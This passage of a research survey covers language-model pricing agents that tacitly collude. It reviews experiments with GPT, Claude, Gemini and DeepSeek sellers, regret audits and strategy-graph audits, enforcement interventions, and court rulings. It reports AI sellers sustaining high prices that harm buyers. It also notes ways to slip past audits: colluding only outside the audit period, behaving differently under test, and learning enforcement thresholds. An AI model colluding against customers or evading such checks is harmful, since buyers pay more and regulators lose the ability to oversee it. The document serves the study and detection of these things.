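Such sentences are rare, and a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices. Fish and colleagues therefore went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced a seller's notes with one sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the model choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered the price by 0.038, so losing the other notes can't by itself explain both changes. The content of the notes therefore affects the price, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45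 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

Sellers also followed each other's price changes, but only weakly. With the cautious prompt, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other lowered its next price by about 0.01 on average. If the cut lasted, the same estimates imply that the other's price would eventually fall by about 0.02. Undercutting would then be profitable: if both sellers charge 1.80, each earns 32.7, but if one cuts its price to 1.70 and the other follows only to 1.78, the first earns 34.5. The rival might respond more strongly to a large cut than these averages suggest. But if the averages are representative, the sellers avoided a price war that their rivals would probably not have started.

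Fish and colleagues changed the aggressive prompt to also tell sellers that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price stayed at 1.69, and a seller's notes became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

### Sellers with different aims or information

Most of these markets had two sellers with the same model and the same prompt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied one feature at a time in the same market. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted sellers a discount factor of 0. They ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped a run once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

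| Sellers | Average price | Premium over competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| **Both patient** | 1.80 | 22% |
| **Both short-sighted** | 1.47 | 0% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 1.62 | 10% |
| **One unable to see its rival's prices** | 1.58 | 7% |
| **One with a smaller version of the model** | 1.78 | 21% |
| **Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning** | 1.58 | 8% |
| **Language model and Q-learner with a frozen strategy** | 1.51 | 2% |

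Prices never settled in the two markets with a Q-learner, so the last two rows give the lower of the two prices in round 1,000.

If a rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues' theoretical condition for sustaining high prices in the pricing table is δ ≥ 3/(3 + 5ρ). The threshold rises from the usual 3/8 to 3/4 if the rival notices only one cut in five. The better-informed seller should therefore be more tempted to undercut, because its rival is less likely to notice. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, that seller did settle at 1.55, just below its rival's 1.60.

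They also report that more sellers make collusion harder, but they measure every premium against the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. The competitive price falls as sellers enter the market, so the following table shows recalculated premiums.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| **3** | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
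| **4** | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| **5** | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues give the last three premiums as 36%, 11% and 3%. Their conclusion that collusion disappears with five sellers is therefore too strong, especially because 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in each run. The three-seller markets ended at the monopoly price of 2.00, perhaps because it is also a round number that everyone can easily settle on.

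A repeat with GPT-5-mini complicates the finding that differences between sellers weaken collusion, because the differences again lowered prices but probably raised profits. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, a patient and a short-sighted seller averaged 2.00, and sellers with unequal information averaged 2.09. Two sellers that both charge 2.31 earn about 23.9 each, little more than under competition, because many customers buy nothing. If both charge 2.00, they earn 33.3 each, almost the monopoly profit.

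Two short-sighted copies of GPT-5-mini charged 1.05, barely above their cost of 1. Either could have more than tripled its profit by raising its price to 1.33 while the other stayed at 1.05. The theory assumes that short-sighted players best respond to each other, but these sellers did not.

### Markets with several model families

Real competitors may also buy their software from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets of four sellers using the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Lee ran each type of market 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The table shows the last 50 rounds of markets where all four sellers used the same model. Profit gain is Calvano and colleagues' measure, on which 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

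| Model | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| **DeepSeek Flash** | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |

The GPT sellers did not compete their profits away. Their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that customers left. In four of the Gemini runs, prices got stuck at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. A regulator that looked only at profits could mistake such markets for competitive ones.

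Mixing models had no consistent effect on profit gain. The next table compares the profit gain in each mixed market with the average of the corresponding single-model markets.

| Market | Mixed | Single-model average |
|---|---|---|
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 92% | 76% |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | 73% | 48% |
| **Two Gemini, two GPT** | 35% | 29% |
| **Two Claude, two DeepSeek** | 33% | 52% |
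| **Two Claude, two GPT** | −4% | 32% |
| **Two GPT, two DeepSeek** | −11% | 4% |
| **One of each** | 2% | 40% |

When Gemini ran half the sellers, it seems to have raised the others' prices, because it started with the highest price and stopped adjusting while its price was still high. With only one Gemini seller among four, half the runs ended near the competitive profit. None of the seven differences is statistically significant on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, so the evidence comes from the overall pattern. GPT's effect on stability is much clearer. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it.

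*Institutional AI* (2026) studied markets in which pairs of sellers choose quantities. According to Lee, it found about as much collusion between models from different companies as between copies of the same model. This is compatible with Keppo and colleagues' main experiments, in which prices fell when sellers differed in their aims, information or type of algorithm, but not when they differed only in model size. Having sellers use models from different companies may do little to protect customers if the models all have the same instructions and see the same data.

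### Who gains from leading

In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That small difference in price led to a profit gain of 87% for DeepSeek and 59% for Gemini. DeepSeek also earned more than Claude when those two shared a market, Claude earned more than Gemini, and GPT earned less than any of them. The order changed slightly in the market with one seller of each model, where Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

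The model that keeps the price up thus earns less than the one that prices just below it, just as the seller that always charged 5 did in the earlier logit example. Keeping the price up was still profitable for Gemini in the market with DeepSeek, where it earned nearly twice the competitive profit. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave one GPT-4 seller the cautious prompt and the other the aggressive one. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the aggressive seller charged less than the cautious one and earned more.

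Gemini's disadvantage lasted because it seldom retaliated. After round 30, Gemini responded to only 22% of new undercuts by lowering its own price in the next round, and Claude responded this way to 18%. A seller that dropped to 1.50 while its three rivals stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. But Claude changed its price in only 3% of these later rounds and Gemini in 8%, so they rarely found out what a cut would earn. The sellers' failure to try other prices therefore explains the high prices better than a threat of punishment does, although many of Lee's cases were small cuts, and a large one might have provoked more retaliation.

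The sellers' notes are a poor guide to which models collude. DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53% of rounds and Claude's in 4%, although Claude's markets were much more collusive. Models may write about price wars because they are in one at the time.

### What the seller can see

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two agent designs in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. The first agent saw the full record of both sellers' prices and set one price each round. The second saw a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, assigned probabilities to a list of prices from which the software drew. When two agents of the first kind competed, prices stayed high and buyers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade. When two agents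 of the second kind competed, prices fell almost to cost and buyers kept 95%.

To find out which feature was responsible, Bichler and colleagues started with the first design in the logit market and changed one feature at a time. Letting the agent choose probabilities instead of a price left prices at the monopoly level. Either hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history cut the premium over the competitive price roughly in half, and doing both lowered it further. The agents' notes discussed the rival in at least 96% of cases when the agents saw full histories that included the rival's prices, but in at most 6% when they saw only summaries without those prices. An agent that sees only its own results has much the same information as a bandit algorithm, and it seems to behave more like one.

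But hiding prices from one seller does not always restore competition. In one run with visible prices, an agent of the first kind stayed at the price ceiling of 0.36 for the last 100 rounds. Its rival, which chose probabilities, matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise priced one step lower, which earned it 66% of the profit. In another run, the rival could not see prices but learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The market price averaged 0.26, still about twice the competitive level, and the rival earned 71% of the profit.

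Fictitious play also does well against a language model that keeps prices up. Bichler and colleagues matched such a model with a seller that used fictitious play with extra weight on recent rounds. The language model earned 46% of the profit over 100 rounds, but only about 35% in the last 40. A best response to a high price is usually a slightly lower one, so a short-sighted learner can profit by undercutting a rival that keeps its price high.

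Language models did better against learners that see only their own profits. Agents of the second kind earned 71 to 72% of the profit over 2,000 rounds against Exp3, UCB and two other standard algorithms, because they adapted faster and undercut rivals that were still exploring. Firms may therefore have a reason to adopt language models even in markets where this does not raise prices.

### Learned in play or brought from training

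Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners began with no knowledge of markets, so their collusive behaviour must have developed during play. A language model's training data probably include economics textbooks, antitrust cases and perhaps papers about these very experiments. Theorems on learning dynamics describe how behaviour changes from a given starting point, but not how a language model's training produces that starting point.

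Lee's opening prices show the influence of training most directly. In all 220 cases, Gemini opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, before either had any history to learn from. The effect of wording also suggests that training matters, since Fish and colleagues' two prompts described the same market. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* also reports that results in a two-seller market differed between English and Portuguese, although the language does not change the sellers' incentives.

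Language-model sellers can also collude without any shared experience. Gemini and Claude reached a profit gain of 92% this way, while Q-learners lost most of their gain with unfamiliar partners. The two models seem to share tendencies, such as setting a high initial price and keeping prices stable, that make long joint training unnecessary.

Sellers' responses to one another still have a large effect on where prices end up. Gemini's average price was 2.29 among copies of itself, 1.85 with DeepSeek and 1.45 in the market with one of each model. In the first 30 rounds, its price moved strongly towards its cheapest rival's, but after that it largely stopped responding. Bichler and colleagues' results also show that the same model can price near the monopoly level or near cost, depending on the information it receives.

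Fictitious play over strategies could combine the two explanations, with a language model's training serving as the starting weights that lead sellers to high or low prices. If training leads both sellers to expect that a price cut will start a price war, neither cuts its price, so neither gets evidence against that expectation. The theory can then explain why high prices last, but not why the sellers expected a price war.

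An experimenter could separate the influence of training from that of past play by giving sellers an invented history in which undercutting had repeatedly gone unpunished. A seller that learned mainly from past play should start to undercut, while one that relied mainly on training might keep its price high. Unfamiliar demand and costs would also make it harder for a model to rely on published results.

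Training can respond to what happens in markets. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers that use the same model, whose tendency to recommend high prices changes each time it is retrained. If the model's output follows this tendency only loosely, competition is the only long-run outcome. Above a critical level of consistency, collusion can also last, depending on where the model starts. Learning dynamics matter here too, but the learning happens when the model is retrained, not between rounds of the game.

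### From simulated sellers to real markets

Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues, and Lee all took their demand formula and its main settings from Calvano and colleagues, so their results are less independent than they look. In the market they share, costs never change, no new sellers enter and customers do not remember past prices. Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and gave one seller a better product, but prices still stayed above the competitive level. None of these markets had more than five sellers.

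The runs are also short. If prices changed once every ten minutes, Lee's runs would last less than a day and a half, and those of Keppo and colleagues would last at most a week. Lee found almost the same outcomes after 300 rounds as after 200, but that is little evidence about a market that operates for years. Computing costs limited Keppo and colleagues to ten runs per condition, and Bichler and colleagues ran many of their mixed markets only once.

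Results for one model may not hold for its successor, or even for the same model with a different setting. Bichler and colleagues had two GPT-5.6 Terra sellers compete, one given the full price history and the other a summary. Without reasoning, both stayed near the price ceiling and split the profit equally. With reasoning on, the price was almost as high, but the seller with the full history took 96% of the profit. Lee's results come from cheap models with little or no reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently.

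The experiments may also underestimate the problem, because most of them let the models communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models colluded using other ways to communicate.

Firms have begun to let language models set real prices. Keppo and colleagues mention Delta Air Lines, which uses generative AI for some of its domestic fares, and a small shop where Anthropic let Claude set the prices. But they noted in early 2026 that such uses were too recent to have produced large-scale public data. The German petrol study cannot supply such data, because the software it examined predates these models.

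## Can these theories help to detect or prevent collusion?

A competition authority often has only a record of prices, which doesn't show what keeps them high. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that sellers' programs log enough extra data for an audit. It calls a seller non-collusive if its prices were close to best responses to the market it faced, and measures how close they were by calibrated regret, another name for swap regret.

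A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do. The standard also allows sellers' prices to move together for innocent reasons. If business hotels all charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher, each may be best responding.

An example from Hartline, Long and Zhang shows why they don't use external regret. Buyers value each of two products at a random amount between 0 and 1, and seller 1 has a unit cost of 0.1. Seller 2 always charges 0.66, although its competitive price is about 0.55. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which earns it 0.178 per buyer. The best single price would have earned 0.177, so seller 1 has no external regret. But it would have earned 0.191 by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it has swap regret.

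### How the audit works

In every round, the seller's program records the probability it gave to each price, the price it then drew, and how much it sold. The auditor needs neither the source code nor the rivals' prices.

The main difficulty is that nobody observes how much the seller would have sold at other prices. The audit estimates this from the seller's own random choices. Suppose a seller charges 3 in a random 10% of rounds and sells to 40% of buyers when it does. The audit counts each sale at that price as ten sales, and counts zero for rounds with any other price. The average over all rounds is 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.4, which is the correct sales rate at a price of 3. This works because the rounds in which the seller charges 3 are chosen at random, so they are representative of the rest.

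The auditor may not know the seller's cost either, so it sets a range of plausible costs, estimates the regret for each, and uses the lowest estimate. The seller passes if this estimate plus a margin of error is no more than twice a target level.

The number of rounds needed to bring the margin of error down to ε is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kp/ε)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of prices, p is the highest price, π is the smallest probability the seller gives to any price, and 1 − α is the level of confidence. Suppose a seller has 15 prices and picks one completely at random in 5% of rounds. For 95% confidence and a margin of 5% of the highest price, the formula gives about 150 billion rounds. A shop with a million sales a day, each counting as a round, would need about 400 years. With only two prices the number falls to 27 million, which is still about 520 years at one price change every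 ten minutes.

A margin of 5% may also be too coarse. In the logit market where the competitive price is 2 and the highest price is 5, two sellers that always charge 3 have a regret of only 0.06 a round, about 1% of the highest price. A margin that small would require about 20 times as much data. The formula gives enough data for any market, so an audit may need much less in practice. But Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) that the requirement is large and that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

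### Prices a seller never tries

The original audit requires sellers to use every price with some probability. Hartline, Wang and Zhang drop this requirement, since a seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices. For a price that a seller never charged, their version calculates regret on the most pessimistic assumption, which is that the seller would have sold as much at that price as the data allow.

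This matters little for a seller that charges 2.99 and never 3.00, because a seller can't sell more at a higher price than it did at a lower one. But if a seller charges only 2 and 3, and sells to half of all buyers at 2, the auditor has to assume that it could also have sold to half of them at 2.90. To pass the audit, the seller must try some prices between 2 and 3.

This puts the burden of proof on the seller. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that no audit that is more lenient about missing data can reliably fail sellers with high regret.

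The audit also requires the probability of each price, but a language model that outputs a single price doesn't provide this. Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest using the frequency of each price over a period instead, if the seller's behaviour changes slowly enough.

### What passing proves

A seller that passes the audit has shown that its prices during the audit period were nearly optimal for some plausible cost. The result applies only to that run of the program, so a program that decides at random whether to collude passes if it happens not to collude during the audit.

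If every seller passes at its true cost, their joint play is close to a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, and in a logit market prices are close to competitive. But the audit can be wrong about the cost. In the logit example, a unit cost of 1 would raise the competitive price from 2 to 3. Two sellers that have no costs and always charge 3 therefore look exactly like competitive sellers with a cost of 1, and they pass if the auditor considers that cost plausible. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem with Q-learners that had reached high prices. These learners failed the audit when it used a narrow range of costs but passed when the range extended far above the true cost. An authority would have to investigate costs separately, perhaps by requiring pricing software to log the cost its user enters.

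Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion. A seller may explore too little for the audit to reach a conclusion, or it may be bad at setting prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that good algorithms are readily available and that no profit-seeking firm has a sound reason to use a bad one. But a firm may not know that its algorithm is bad. The GPT sellers in Lee's experiment, whose high prices drove customers away, would probably fail the audit.

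### Foresight without agreement

The audit holds rivals' prices fixed, so it penalises a seller that keeps its price high because it expects retaliation. A different measure, policy regret, compares a seller's profit with what another policy would have earned after rivals responded to it. Hartline, Long and Zhang reject this measure for regulation because sellers with low policy regret can sustain collusive prices.

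The same issue arises when only one seller plans ahead. In the logit example, seller A always charges 5 and seller B learns to charge 3.93. B passes the audit, but Hartline, Wang and Zhang point out that A fails, so a rule covering every seller would still prevent the high prices.

The objection is that A has agreed to nothing and has only anticipated how B will behave, as a good manager might. The audit gives the right result here if the aim is to protect buyers, since both prices are far above the competitive level of 2, but the wrong result if the aim is to detect an agreement. A law that required sellers to pass the audit would therefore prohibit more than collusion.

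### Reading pricing policies as a graph

An audit based on regret uses a seller's past behavior, whereas *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) examines how the seller would behave. The paper assumes that an authority can query the sellers' programs and that the programs don't change or choose at random. The authority queries each program for the price it would set after every possible recent history, and draws the results as a graph.

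In a strategy graph, each node is a state of the market, such as "A priced high and B priced low", and an arrow leads to the state that follows in the next round. This differs from a graphical game, where the nodes are players and the edges show who affects whose payoff. If two sellers remember one round, their strategy graph has four nodes when each can choose between two prices, and 225 when each can choose among 15.

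Since each state has exactly one arrow out, play always ends in an attractor, which is either a single state or a repeating cycle. Collusive strategies tend to send play through a punishment before it returns to high prices. The table compares three pairs of strategies in the pricing table. Where a graph splits into separate parts, the numbers describe the largest part, as in Eschenbaum and Meylahn's method.

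| Both sellers' strategy | Attractor | States leading straight to it, including itself | Most states routed through one other state, including that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always price low** | Both low | 4 | 1 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | Both high | 2 | 3 |
| **Punish for ever** | Both low | 3 | 1 |

With win-stay, lose-shift, every route back to high prices passes through the state where both prices are low. An auditor can see this bottleneck without knowing which prices the nodes stand for. But the method misses permanent punishment, because the state where both prices are high is cut off from the others and the rest of the graph looks competitive.

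Eschenbaum and Meylahn first checked these measures on a three-price market with 101 known equilibria. At most one state passed through any bottleneck in the competitive equilibria, compared with five to eight in the fully collusive ones. However, 27 of the 28 equilibria they classed as competitive contained a hidden high-price state protected by permanent punishment.

They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market. The size of the largest bottleneck had a correlation of 0.67 with profit gain, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation in profit. The number of states leading directly to the attractor had a correlation of −0.67 with profit gain. Both measures also tracked profit gain under a second learning algorithm and when sellers were matched with unfamiliar rivals. The learned strategies rarely used permanent punishment to sustain high prices.

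Eschenbaum and Meylahn present the method as a screen for deciding where an authority should look, and they give no cut-off that would separate collusion from competition. The graph doesn't show whether prices are high or whether undercutting pays, so the apparent punishment in den Boer and colleagues' example could mislead an authority. If the authority also knew the sellers' profits, it could check by computing each seller's best reply.

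The authority must also make sure it queries the program the firm actually uses. Hartline, Long and Zhang mention Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. And the method doesn't extend easily to language models. Two models that each see the past 100 rounds and choose among 15 prices could face more than 10²³⁵ histories, and a model may respond differently to the same history each time.

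### Learning a graphical game from behaviour

Both audits examine sellers that an authority has already selected. In a market with hundreds of sellers, it would help to know first who affects whom. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Graphical Games* (Honorio, 2016) studies how to infer a network game when only the players' actions are visible.

Honorio assumes that each observation is one combination of all players' actions. With some probability it is a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), and otherwise it is one of the remaining combinations. Within each group, every combination is equally likely. The method searches for the network game that makes the observed data most likely.

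If at most k others influence each of n players, and k stays small as the network grows, the number of observations needed is of order kn(log n)². If everyone may influence everyone else, it is of order n² log n. Honorio shows that no method can succeed with a smaller order of observations. Going from 20 to 200 players therefore multiplies the number needed by about 31 in a sparse network and by about 177 in a dense one. These figures don't include computing time, and Honorio leaves the search for a fast method to later work.

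Even unlimited data of this kind would recover only the set of equilibria, not the game itself, because different games can have the same equilibria. In the pricing table, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to price low. The same is true if the two sellers operate in separate markets and each earns more from a low price. Their actions therefore can't show whether there is an edge between the sellers, let alone how large the payoffs are.

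The direction of influence can be just as hard to recover. Suppose two radio operators choose between channels A and B, and are always on different ones. Both may want to avoid interference, or one may want to while the other doesn't care. The pure equilibria are (A, B) and (B, A) in either case, so we can't tell from the data who reacts to whom.

The method is even less reliable when sellers collude. If two sellers in the pricing table always price high because each fears retaliation, the method treats that outcome as an equilibrium of the stage game. It then infers payoffs that make a high price the best response, so the sellers appear competitive. It also ignores the order of the observations, so it misses how sellers react to each other over time.

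The method could still help an authority predict which combinations of actions are stable. Honorio cites work that used voting records to identify influential US senators. To learn which sellers in a market react to which others, an authority would do better to study how each price responds to earlier prices, especially after a change that affects only one seller, such as a local tax.

### Changing the algorithms

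An authority could try to prevent collusion by restricting how sellers' programs learn. If every program had to be domination-avoiding, prices in a logit market would end up close to competitive levels. Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner have proposed a "pricing wrapper", a monitoring program attached to a firm's existing algorithm so that the two together have low regret. Firms would not have to replace their software. The kind of regret matters, though, because sellers with low external regret can still charge high prices.

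Rules about exploration or recall are less dependable, because their effect varies with the algorithm. Constant exploration keeps prices down among sellers that compare average profits, but not always among Q-learners with coupled estimates. Those Q-learners also have no memory, so limiting recall wouldn't lower their prices. In the earlier example of Wang and Wu's model, if sellers had to explore equally often whatever they earned, prices would be high in about 10% of epochs instead of 53% to 99%. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on real pricing software.

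Bichler and colleagues' experiment with language-model sellers more directly supports limiting what programs can see. But buyers also use posted prices to compare sellers, so hiding prices in a real market could weaken competition.

### Changing the incentives

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three interventions in Fish and colleagues' market, with two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 as sellers. The first added a line to the prompt warning that an authority was monitoring the market. The second reduced a seller's profit by expected damages, the chance of detection times its accumulated overcharges. The sellers saw the lower profit but weren't told the reason. The third added another seller that set random prices around 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The table gives average prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds.

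| | Cautious prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **No intervention** | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| **Warning** | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| **Expected damages** | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| **Random third seller** | 1.33 | 1.29 |

With the cautious prompt, the warning removed more than half of the premium over the competitive price, and damages removed most of it. The third seller had the largest effect, but it also lowered the competitive price to about 1.38 and took customers from the other two, so the result doesn't show that it disrupted collusion. Each figure comes from only seven runs.

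The damages scheme also assumes that the authority knows the competitive and monopoly prices, which it uses to calculate the chance of detection and the overcharge. An authority with that knowledge could regulate prices directly and wouldn't need to detect collusion.

*Institutional AI* tested enforcement based on firms' observable behavior. Pairs of language-model firms sold two products and chose how much of each to produce. They could collude by dividing the market, so that each firm dominated one product. In one version, the prompt included a ban on collusion. In another, the firms were subject to published rules, and a separate program checked for signs of market division and responded with warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Firms could also earn back their good standing.

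The study ran each version 90 times with six combinations of models. It graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms specialised and dominated their products compared with the Nash equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average grade** | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The ban made little difference overall, though the average grade rose from 2.9 to 3.6 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the grade for all six combinations.

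The rules are based on the theory that, to deter collusion, the chance of detection times the sanction must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the pricing table, colluding earns each seller 5 more per round, so if the authority detects it with a probability of 10%, the sanction has to be at least 50. The experiment involved 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, so it doesn't show that the threat of sanctions alone would have been enough. The rules also punished much the same patterns that the study used to measure collusion. Firms that learned the thresholds might find a form of collusion that both the rules and the grades miss.

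### What the courts require

Authorities can impose sanctions only for conduct that the law prohibits. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The most important recent ruling on pricing software is *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, which the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued on 29 July 2026.

Hotel guests in Atlantic City sued several casino-hotels and Cendyn, the company behind a pricing program called Rainmaker. They alleged that each hotel continuously gave the program its non-public room prices and occupancy figures, and that the program used all the hotels' data to recommend prices. The hotels allegedly accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. According to the complaint, they rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them.

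A lower court had dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels themselves. The Third Circuit reversed, holding that the allegations, if true, plausibly describe a price-fixing agreement that operates through the software. It did not decide whether the hotels had colluded or how the program works, so the guests still have to prove their case.

Under American law, similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough to show an agreement. Claimants also need "plus factors", such as a motive to collude, conduct against a firm's own interests, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. The court noted that a casino-hotel has a special reason to fill its rooms, because guests also gamble. Keeping prices high while rooms stood empty therefore made little sense unless each hotel expected the others to do the same. The court also relied on the alleged exchange of confidential data and a Cendyn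 executive's advice to avoid a "race to the bottom".

The hotels argued that they could override the recommendations. The court answered that firms fix prices when they agree on them, even if they don't always keep to the agreement. It also rejected a comparison with petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas, because those stations don't pool confidential data to produce each other's prices.

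Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit's ruling as the first by a federal appeals court to let claims of algorithmic price fixing survive a motion to dismiss. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case about Cendyn's software and hotels in Las Vegas, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in April 2026. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, suggest that the new ruling may lead the Supreme Court to take up the question. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus among courts, which let claims go forward if competitors' non-public data were pooled to recommend prices, but dismiss claims of an agreement between competitors if the data were not pooled.

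Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position by "one or more undertakings". It doesn't require an agreement, so it could in principle apply to sellers that dominate a market together. But holding a dominant position is not itself an abuse, so an authority would have to prove both joint dominance and abusive conduct, such as unfair prices.

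### Separate programs and public prices

Suppose two sellers buy different programs from different companies, and each program reads only the other seller's posted prices. Both programs learn to respond to price cuts, and prices stay high. This is collusion by Harrington's definition, but the sellers have no common software supplier, shared data or communication from which a court could infer an agreement. Hartline, Long and Zhang quote the US Supreme Court's description of tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

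Better detection would not solve this problem. High regret resembles one of the plus factors, conduct against a firm's own interests. But the Third Circuit noted that in a market with few sellers, such conduct may show only that the sellers anticipate each other's reactions. A strategy graph full of punishments would show the same thing. Even if both audits provided strong evidence that two programs depend on each other, a court could still find no agreement.

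Courts have also hesitated because they see no workable remedy. Hartline, Long and Zhang quote a 1988 opinion in which Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. Such an order is hard to impose on a manager, but a program can follow it, and a regret audit could check whether it does. Harrington has proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties, which would remove the need to prove an agreement.

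A rule that prohibited only punishment would miss sellers like Gemini and Claude in Lee's experiment, which seldom retaliated. A regret audit could still flag them if they had tried enough prices to provide the data it needs.
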